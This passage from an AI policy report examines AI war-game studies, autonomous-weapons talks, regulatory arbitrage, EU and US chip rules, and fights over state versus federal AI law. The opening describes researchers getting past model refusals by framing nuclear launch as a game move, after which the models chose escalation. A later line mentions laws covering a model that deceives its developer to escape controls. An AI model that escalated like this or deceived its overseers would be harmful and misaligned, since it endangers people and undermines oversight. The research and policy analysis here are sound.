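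The rules of these games encourage aggression too. Payne's states were fictional and played to win. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected victory, made a nuclear launch the surest way to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a game, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models could not negotiate or ask for more information. When the researchers retested escalation questions and let the models reject all the listed options, the models did so in 19% of cases.

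*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that real crisis exercises have fixed roles, limited actions and structured rounds of decisions. Real governments also have advisers who disagree, allies who call, and leaders who fear for their families. Rivera and colleagues point out that people in similar war games tend to act more cautiously than the models did, but neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included a human comparison group.

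The simulations are therefore poor evidence of how likely AI is to start a nuclear war, but better evidence that a model's advice can change when a deadline is added, the language is switched or the question is repeated. This inconsistency alone is a good reason to require approval before a model acts, and to ask it several times before relying on its advice.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

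The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The report set out possible elements of an agreement but left open whether the agreement should be binding.

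The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a binding agreement within one year.

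The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an agreement and recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, which CNA attributes to their wish for more freedom to develop such weapons. According to VOA, President Trump also said that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

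Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to A News. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted that states had missed the chance to start negotiations at once. Both are partly right, because for the first time in more than ten years of talks the members agreed to draft an international agreement, but any of them can still stop it from becoming binding in 2028.

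Majority voting would have produced a very different result. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. According to the United Nations, a milder resolution passed by 166 votes to 3 in 2024, and the United States did not oppose it. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports a committee vote of 156 to 5 in 2025. Support has stayed broad as the demands have grown, but the United States, which has the largest military budget, has begun voting against the resolutions.

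Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a few states could not block them. A treaty negotiated there would not bind states that refused to join. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, also negotiated outside the convention, went ahead without the United States, Russia and China. In 2025, five members that border Russia announced they would leave. A ban can spread without the major powers, but states may abandon it if they feel threatened by a neighbour that never joined.

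### What Trump and Xi agreed

Two days before the Geneva conference ended, Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and reached an understanding about military AI. The main public account comes from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

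Neither government included the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency said only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. By contrast, when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published what they had agreed, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* shows.

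The new understanding covers more than nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that the two governments have not defined a "major" operation or specified how much a person must take part or how either side would check compliance. If a general approved an operation in which 1,000 drones then chose their own targets, it could satisfy Bessent's wording because a human was involved in the launch, even though nobody approved the individual strikes.

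As Bessent describes it, the understanding applies where human involvement is the smallest disadvantage. A major operation takes days or weeks to prepare, so waiting for a president's approval hardly slows it down, and neither side gains much by cheating. This makes the promise easier to keep, even without inspections. But the understanding does little about target selection, where seconds matter and the pressure to remove people from the decision is strongest.

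Broader voluntary principles have lost support. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a statement of 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles included human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 countries, including the nuclear powers Britain, France and Pakistan.

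According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, more than 60 countries endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024. The latest summit was the first of the three at which neither the United States nor China endorsed the outcome, and RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth. Since the principles create no legal duties, fear of binding rules alone cannot explain the refusals.

### The case against a treaty

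Opponents of a new treaty argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. An army must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon it uses. The Red Cross replies that armies will struggle to obey these rules if they cannot predict or limit what a weapon does. A specific ban is also easier to apply, because investigators can tell from a weapon's design that it targets people, whereas judging whether a strike was disproportionate requires knowing what the commander expected. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already bans blinding lasers, although the general laws of war apply to them too.

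Missile defence is a better argument for speed. A ship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed. But the main proposals would still allow some autonomous weapons. The Red Cross wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A captain could activate a defence system, but only against missiles and for a limited area and time. It is harder to decide whether to allow a system that also shoots at aircraft, because an airliner could fly into the area.

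States may also fear that rivals will sign a treaty and then cheat, especially since an army could turn off human approval with a software change that outsiders would not see. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The risk of cheating is a strong objection to a treaty on target selection that relies only on trust, because cheating there could win a battle.

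The coordination problem is weaker where armies have their own reasons to comply with limits on autonomous weapons. A weapon that attacks unpredictably can kill the soldiers who launched it, and a general who cannot stop an attack cannot offer a ceasefire. Rivals also share an interest in keeping such weapons from others. The UN human rights office warned that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminal organisations, according to A News. Controls on sales could reduce that danger even if the states that agreed to them did not fully trust each other's armies.

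## Regulatory arbitrage between countries

A company that dislikes a country's rules can move at least part of its business elsewhere. An AI company can move its headquarters, the training of its models, or the servers its agents run on, or change the markets where it offers its service, and each of these changes lets it avoid different laws.

| What moves | What the company leaves behind | What still applies |
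|---|---|---|
| Its seat | Taxes and duties for companies based there | Rules of every market where it sells |
| Model training | Local rules on land, power and some uses of data | Rules on selling the finished model, export controls on chips |
| Servers that run an agent | Local rules on data centres | Rules where people use the output, export controls on chips |
| The place where it offers a service | Rules of the market it leaves | Rules of its home country and other markets |

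Customers may not notice when a company moves its headquarters, model training or servers to another country. Someone in Lyon can use an agent whose owner is based in Dubai, whose model was trained in Texas and whose servers are in Malaysia. Lawmakers who want to protect people in Lyon therefore need to tie their rules to something that cannot easily move, such as the customer.

### When moving pays

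Suppose complying with a law costs a firm 30 million, moving the firm's seat costs 20 million, and the country's market yields 100 million in profit before these costs. The table shows what the firm earns, in millions.

| | Law tied to the company's seat | Law tied to the place of sale |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay and comply** | 70 | 70 |
| **Move and keep selling** | 80 | 50 |

If the law covers only companies based in the country, the firm moves. The country loses the firm's taxes and jobs, and its residents keep using a product that no longer follows the law. If the law covers everything sold in the country, moving just adds 20 million to the firm's costs, so it stays and complies. It could avoid the law only by giving up the market, losing 100 million to save 30 million.

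A law tied to the place of sale works less well in a small country. If a firm makes only 25 million in profit there, it will withdraw rather than spend 30 million on compliance. Even in a large market, a firm can decide separately whether to offer each product or feature. If a new feature adds 10 million to the profit from a phone, but complying with the law costs 30 million only if the phone has that feature, the firm will drop the feature and keep selling the phone.

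### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Whether the European Union's AI Act applies depends mostly on where AI is sold and used. Article 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI, and providers and users elsewhere if people use the output in the EU.

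The rule on output blocks a simple form of arbitrage. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes an EU company that hires a foreign contractor to process European data with a high-risk AI system and send back the results. The Act can apply even though nobody sold or ran the system in the EU. A bank in Frankfurt therefore cannot avoid the rules on credit scoring by having a contractor score its applicants on servers in another country.

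The law is less clear about output that reaches the EU by chance. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that Article 2 applies when output "is used" in the EU, while a recital, part of the law's introduction, refers to output "intended to be used" there. Suppose a consultancy in Chile uses AI to write a report for a local client, who forwards it to an office in Madrid. The consultancy would seem to fall under the article's wording but not the recital's. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but cannot let them override its articles. The EU amended other parts of Article 2 in 2026 but did not change this wording.

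The EU also has to be able to enforce its rules. It can fine a company with European offices or keep its products off the EU market, but it has little power over a foreign firm with no assets or customers in Europe.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. This can happen when firms follow the rules everywhere because a single version of a product is cheaper. Suppose a separate European version costs a firm 15 million a year. The firm will sell the European version worldwide if doing so would lose it 5 million in other markets, but will keep two versions if the loss would be 25 million.

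Some AI rules are more likely to spread between countries than others. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities because the EU requires it, the same test covers the model everywhere else, and training a second, untested model would be very expensive. A rule that requires labels on AI-generated images is less likely to spread, because software can show the labels to users in one country and hide them in another.

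EU rules can also spread if other governments copy them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only limited signs of this. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in all four areas of governance it examined, and they were converging on similar institutions but not on binding duties for companies that build general-purpose models. Ten had provisions on reporting AI incidents. Most of these provisions specified who should receive a report but neither a deadline nor a consequence for failing to send one, and only three specified both.

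These findings are evidence against the idea that governments are copying the EU's duties, but not against the idea that firms choose to apply EU rules worldwide. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes several possible futures, including one in which developers of open models gradually adopt responsible release practices, partly to keep access to the European market.

### Products that reach Europe late or not at all

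GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

The researchers tentatively blamed regulation, mainly data protection law, for 56 of the 68 cases. They blamed other factors, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, for nine. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026.

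The EU missed out on more AI releases than the UK, even though their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. If so, regulators could prevent some delays by giving clear guidance early, without weakening the law.

The delays have rarely kept Europeans from the best model. The main exception was the chatbot version of Claude 3 Opus, which reached the EU 71 days late while the model was ranked top. Developers there could still build on the model from the start. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model.

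Withholding continues, though. In September 2026, Apple launched a new AI version of its Siri assistant in the UK but left it off iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. Apple did not give its exact reasons, but the analyst Ben Wood told ITPro that Apple's closed privacy system does not comply with EU rules. This resembles the phone example because Apple can withhold Siri and still sell iPhones.

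Smaller firms more often change their products. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that a third of surveyed European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, while 60% had not.

In all these cases, companies changed what they offered in Europe rather than where they were based, as we would expect from the example when a law is tied to the place of sale. The law achieves part of its aim because Europeans do not get products that break it, but they also lose any benefits those products would have brought.

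### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

There is better evidence that computing has moved. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could not buy the chips but could rent them in a data centre in another country. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and only data crossed the border.

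Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel thought much of the new capacity was for TikTok's owner ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Cheap land and power may have attracted some of these data centres even without the export controls, so the figure does not show how much capacity moved because of them.

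On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its main parts are:

1. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will rent more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another listed country.
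2. A data centre also needs permission if it starts renting out chips in this way after they arrive. Centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.
3. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead.
4. Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the user belongs to a US company and the supplier files monthly reports.

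The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

The rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a Chinese company gains nothing by choosing servers in a different country. The United States cannot easily send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre, but it can deny the centre more chips. This gives it power over data centres similar to the EU's power over companies that want European customers, but only as long as the centres need American technology. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

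The rule's limit applies to a single data centre or to linked centres that share work, so a company could presumably avoid it by renting smaller amounts of computing power in several unlinked centres. That would be of little use for training a large model, which needs many chips working together, but it could be enough to run many agents. The rule also gives companies a new reason to hide who owns them or to move their headquarters out of China.

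VOA reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese interests. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it is too early to know how much it has reduced rentals.

### Threats to leave

Lawmakers usually don't know how much it would cost a firm to move, and a threat to move is poor evidence that the firm would go, because it can gain from the threat even if it would stay. Suppose that, in the example of the law tied to the company's seat, moving costs 40 million instead of 20 million. The firm will not leave, since complying costs only 30 million. But if it persuades lawmakers that it will, and they halve the cost of compliance to keep it, the firm saves 15 million.

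In 2024, Meta decided not to launch its latest multimodal Llama model in Europe, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to CEPA, a US think tank. It also drafted an open letter calling for regulatory certainty, which more than 50 companies signed, including Ericsson and Spotify. Meta lost some European users by withholding the model, but the other companies gave up almost nothing when they signed the letter, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether any of them would leave.

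Some governments advertise light rules. The Japanese government, for example, has said it wants Japan to be the most AI-friendly country in the world, and the country's 2025 AI law contains no fines. Such statements may attract investment, but they are not evidence that any company has moved to escape stricter rules.

### Why governments may weaken their rules

The fear that firms will move can put pressure on lawmakers even if few do. Suppose two countries each regulate the AI firms that have their seat there, and each hosts one firm that brings in 20 million in taxes and wages. Unsafe products would do 12 million of harm in each country. If one country has strict rules and the other lax ones, the firm in the strict country moves to the lax one, and both firms sell unsafe products in both countries. The table shows the results in millions, with Country A's first.

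| | Country B is strict | Country B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A is strict** | 20, 20 | −12, 28 |
| **Country A is lax** | 28, −12 | 8, 8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries end up with lax rules and 8 million each instead of 20 million. If each country's law instead covers everything sold there, neither firm gains by moving. A strict country then keeps its 20 million and avoids the harm, while a lax one ends up with 8 million, so each country does best to be strict even without an agreement.

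Governments may relax AI laws to keep companies from withholding products, or to help their own firms advance faster than foreign rivals. Bengio and colleagues note that countries may find it harder to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think other countries are not doing the same.

### The Digital Omnibus as a test

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, is a useful test of whether such pressure weakens rules. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties now apply from August 2028.

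The official reasons for the delay are mostly practical. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that would help companies comply and the national authorities that would supervise them were both late, and keeping the original date would have raised costs too much. But the European Commission had also presented its proposal as part of a programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce regulatory burden.

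Civil society groups warned that the delays would weaken safeguards for the riskiest systems (Henning 2026, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*). Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system in early 2027 will have less protection than they would have had under the original timetable. Data protection authorities were also critical, but the objections described in Mondaq's *Europe's AI rulebook is taking shape but the technology is not waiting* mostly concern a related proposal to narrow the definition of personal data.

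The Omnibus made some rules lighter and others stricter. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still support their learning. The law also bans AI systems that create images of child sexual abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent. It gives the EU's AI Office sole authority over more of the systems that companies build on their own models, which leaves companies less room to look for the most lenient regulator among the member states.

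FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, told its members that the law was not a general slowdown in enforcement, because the AI Office's full powers to investigate and enforce took effect on 2 August. Lawmakers would have had good reason to postpone these powers too if they had mainly feared that frontier developers would withhold their models. A company also could not have escaped the high-risk duties by moving abroad, since they apply to anyone who sells in the EU.

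The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence of a race to weaken regulation. Late technical standards are enough to explain the delay, although the wish to help European firms probably made it more attractive. If the standards are ready in 2027 and lawmakers postpone the duties again, that will be stronger evidence, because late standards could not explain the second delay.

### The case for different rules

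Giving every country the same rules to stop arbitrage would have drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues write that international coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and makes it harder for a country to fit its rules to its own culture, economy and institutions. It can also take years of negotiation between countries with different priorities and values.

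Trying different AI rules is important because nobody yet knows which work best. Researchers could link delayed releases to enforcement because enforcement differed between the EU and the UK, and they could not have made that comparison under a single global regulator.

Uniform rules may also be unachievable. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that shared standards with binding enforcement are unrealistic while countries distrust each other and have different priorities. It recommends starting with national measures, agreements between pairs of countries such as the United States and Britain, and trials in particular sectors. It argues for starting early because countries' ability to carry out the International Health Regulations, the global rules on disease outbreaks, has lagged behind their promises. A firm can avoid such partial agreements by moving to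 a country that has not joined, so they work best when they cover the main markets or the main suppliers of chips.

### When differences harm other countries

Many differences between countries' AI rules do little harm abroad. If France requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and Japan doesn't, each country's choice affects its own residents. Companies have to keep track of both countries' rules, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous.

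The case for common rules is strongest when harm crosses borders and the affected country cannot prevent it by regulating what firms sell there. For example, if a country lets anyone rent agents on its servers without checks, criminals can use them to defraud people elsewhere. The victims' countries cannot deter these criminals by threatening to shut them out of their markets, because the criminals never sought permission to sell there. Only the country that hosts the servers, or a country that supplies its chips, can do much about the fraud. A minimum standard for host countries would deal with this problem and still leave countries free to differ on other rules.

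Most countries depend on decisions made elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that about 65% of notable AI models in 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. If a small country writes its own rules for these models, developers may withdraw instead of complying. The country can reduce this risk by copying the rules of a large market, since developers that already follow them there have little extra to pay. But the copied rules will suit the larger market's priorities rather than its own.

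Strict rules can harm other countries too. Data centre operators in Malaysia and Brazil must now meet American conditions to get advanced chips, even when they have no Chinese customers. According to GovAI, US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model and the restricted version of its more powerful Mythos model. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now limit European access to frontier AI more than regulation does. European governments cannot remove that barrier by relaxing their own rules.

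## Conflicts between national, state and local government

No country can repeal another country's AI law, but a national government can often overrule a state, and a state can often overrule a city. A higher government can therefore end most conflicts between rules inside a country, though it is hard to decide when it should.

### What a single rule gains and loses

A national rule saves companies from doing the same work many times. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned that states may define AI products differently. He said the cost of following every version could drive some services out of some states.

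The case for a common rule among states, as among countries, is strongest when harm crosses borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah who opposes broad preemption, said on the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

States can often act sooner than the national government, and they can try a rule at lower cost. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 states 4 million a year and, if it works, prevents harm worth 10 million in each. Lawmakers think it has a 30% chance of working, so a state that adopts it loses 1 million on average in the first year. If all 50 states adopt it at once, they lose 50 million on average. If one state goes first and the others copy it only if it succeeds, the trial loses 1 million on average. The other 49 states also provide a comparison, which a national trial would lack.

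This advantage depends on seeing results quickly. A state can learn within a year or two whether a rule on chatbots for children reduces complaints. It would learn little from a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe that might happen once in 30 years, because it will probably see no catastrophe in that time with or without the rule.

### Floors and ceilings

Federal preemption can set a minimum that states may exceed (a floor), a maximum that they may not (a ceiling), or both. If Congress required AI developers to report serious incidents within 30 days, states could still set a shorter deadline if the rule were only a floor, but not if it were also a ceiling.

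| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No federal law** | 15 days | 60 days | no duty |
| **Federal floor** | 15 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Federal floor and ceiling** | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| **Ban on state rules, no federal rule** | no duty | no duty | no duty |

Under a floor, the developer still has two deadlines but can meet both by reporting everything within 15 days. State A then decides how the developer behaves across the country, although people in other states cannot vote there. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, an essay that mostly defends state laws, acknowledges the concern that California or New York could set a national standard in this way.

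Following the strictest rule works only if the rules are compatible. Schruers gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. If two such laws conflict, a company needs a higher level of government to choose between them, and a minimum standard might leave both in place.

It can also be hard to tell which law is stricter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a June 2026 federal draft with state laws on frontier developers. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state definitions because it did not require actual harm. But only the state laws covered a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. If the federal law set only a minimum standard, a court might have to decide which parts of each state law were more protective.

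### Washington's attempts to override the states

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, close to the case in the last row of the table. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Commonplace reports that supporters then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but withdrew it after strong public opposition.

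President Trump turned to his own powers instead. His executive order of 11 December 2025, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and gave federal officials several tools to use until Congress passed one:

- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
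- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Agencies also had to consider withholding other grants unless a state agreed not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful answers.

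An executive order cannot override state law by itself. Federal law can do so in three ways, according to Mondaq. Congress can state that it is overriding state law (express preemption). Federal rules can be so extensive that they leave no room for state ones (field preemption). A state law can also conflict with a federal law or frustrate its purpose (conflict preemption). Congress has not passed a general AI law, so the first two do not apply, and the administration has to find conflicts between state laws and federal laws written for other purposes.

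In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

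Colorado's 2024 law aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Broadband Breakfast reports that Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. But *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times in June, found no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law. Both accounts may be true if the department joined xAI's case instead of starting its own. Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court had ruled. The new version mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them. EPIC complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements. Governor Jared Polis had also wanted a weaker law, so the lawsuits do not fully explain the change.

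The White House asked Congress for an AI statute in March. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House framework would stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, or penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, control over their own use of AI, and the power to decide where data centres go.

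### How states responded

The pressure worked best on Republican lawmakers. In February, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Fiefia that would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Florida's Republican House speaker refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill because Trump wanted the federal government to be in charge. The White House can therefore prevent a state bill from passing even with a letter or an order that has no power to preempt state law.

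It doesn't always work, even within the party. Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary, 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

Other states went ahead. Tam, in *United States*, lists the main duties that four of them have placed on frontier developers:

- California's law, passed before Trump's order and in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.
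- New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to plan against catastrophic harm, takes effect in January 2027.
- Illinois will require an independent audit every year from 2028, to check whether developers follow their own policies.
- Connecticut's narrower rules cover internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

Illinois shows how states build on each other's laws. Its legislators took elements from the California and New York laws, added the audit and passed the bill almost unanimously, with Republican support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also identifies signs of a consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. A developer can presumably use much of the same framework in each state, so complying with three such laws costs less than three times as much as complying with one.

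### Is there really a patchwork?

Supporters of preemption argue that companies face 50 different sets of rules. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state AI bills introduced in 2026 as evidence of "50 states going in 50 different directions". But most bills fail, and Commonplace reports that 136 of 1,136 became law in 2025. CCIA, which wants a national standard, counts 131 of 1,134.

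Most state AI laws do not regulate private companies. A survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, cited in Commonplace, found that states enacted 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025, of which only 33 (12%) regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The others did things such as fund research, set up task forces or extend existing laws on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

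The figure of 33 is good evidence against the claim that companies face hundreds of state AI laws, but it leaves out 2026, when at least six states passed chatbot laws. Commonplace also reports that 26 laws regulating private AI passed in 2025. If both counts use the same definition, nearly four-fifths of the 33 laws passed in that one year, so the total was rising fast.

A count of state AI laws does not show how many apply to the same company or whether they conflict. Maryland's ban on health insurers relying only on AI to deny care, for example, does not affect a company that sells hiring software. But a single California law can force a change in a product that people use in every state. A better test would be to list every state duty that applies to one product and check whether a single design could meet them all.

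CCIA has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on assumptions about adoption and productivity, and is of little use for measuring what duplicate rules cost companies.

### From a ceiling to a floor in Congress

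Congress moved away from broad preemption during 2026. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, combining federal safety rules with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the provision to get state measures struck down in court. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

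In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Since these are the main subjects of the state frontier laws, the bill could still have blocked much of what states wanted to do. It would have left in place state laws on minors, on companies that use AI, and on business in general.

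On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the clause a minimum standard. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

None of the three major federal proposals made by 4 December would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

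| Proposal | Main sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

State laws would matter most under the FRONTIER Act, because it sets no binding safety standards of its own. Under the SAFE AI Act, they would matter most in the first 18 months, before most of its measures took effect.

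The shift in party control has only partly changed what can pass. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding the federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trump can still veto a bill that sets only a minimum standard. If neither side gives way, the states will continue to write most of the binding rules. A federal minimum would also disappoint companies that wanted uniform rules. They might accept one if it were high enough that few states wanted to exceed it, which is close to what EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed on the December panel.

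### Driverless cars in California

Cities usually have no say in whether driverless cars may operate on their streets. In California, several public bodies divide the authority to permit them.

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Federal road safety agency (NHTSA) | Vehicle safety standards, recalls and investigations |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Permits to test and operate driverless cars |
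| California Public Utilities Commission | Permits to carry paying passengers |
| State and local police | Traffic enforcement |
| Cities | Most streets, fire services and local buses |

NHTSA does not normally approve a car before it goes on sale, but it can investigate soon afterwards. It opened an inquiry into Musk's Cybercab one day after the car's launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

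San Francisco had little power over the driverless taxis on its streets. In August 2023, California's utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise sell rides throughout the city at any hour, although city officials objected that the cars had obstructed firefighters and traffic. The city later sued the commission. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended Cruise's driverless permits, which the city had no authority to do.

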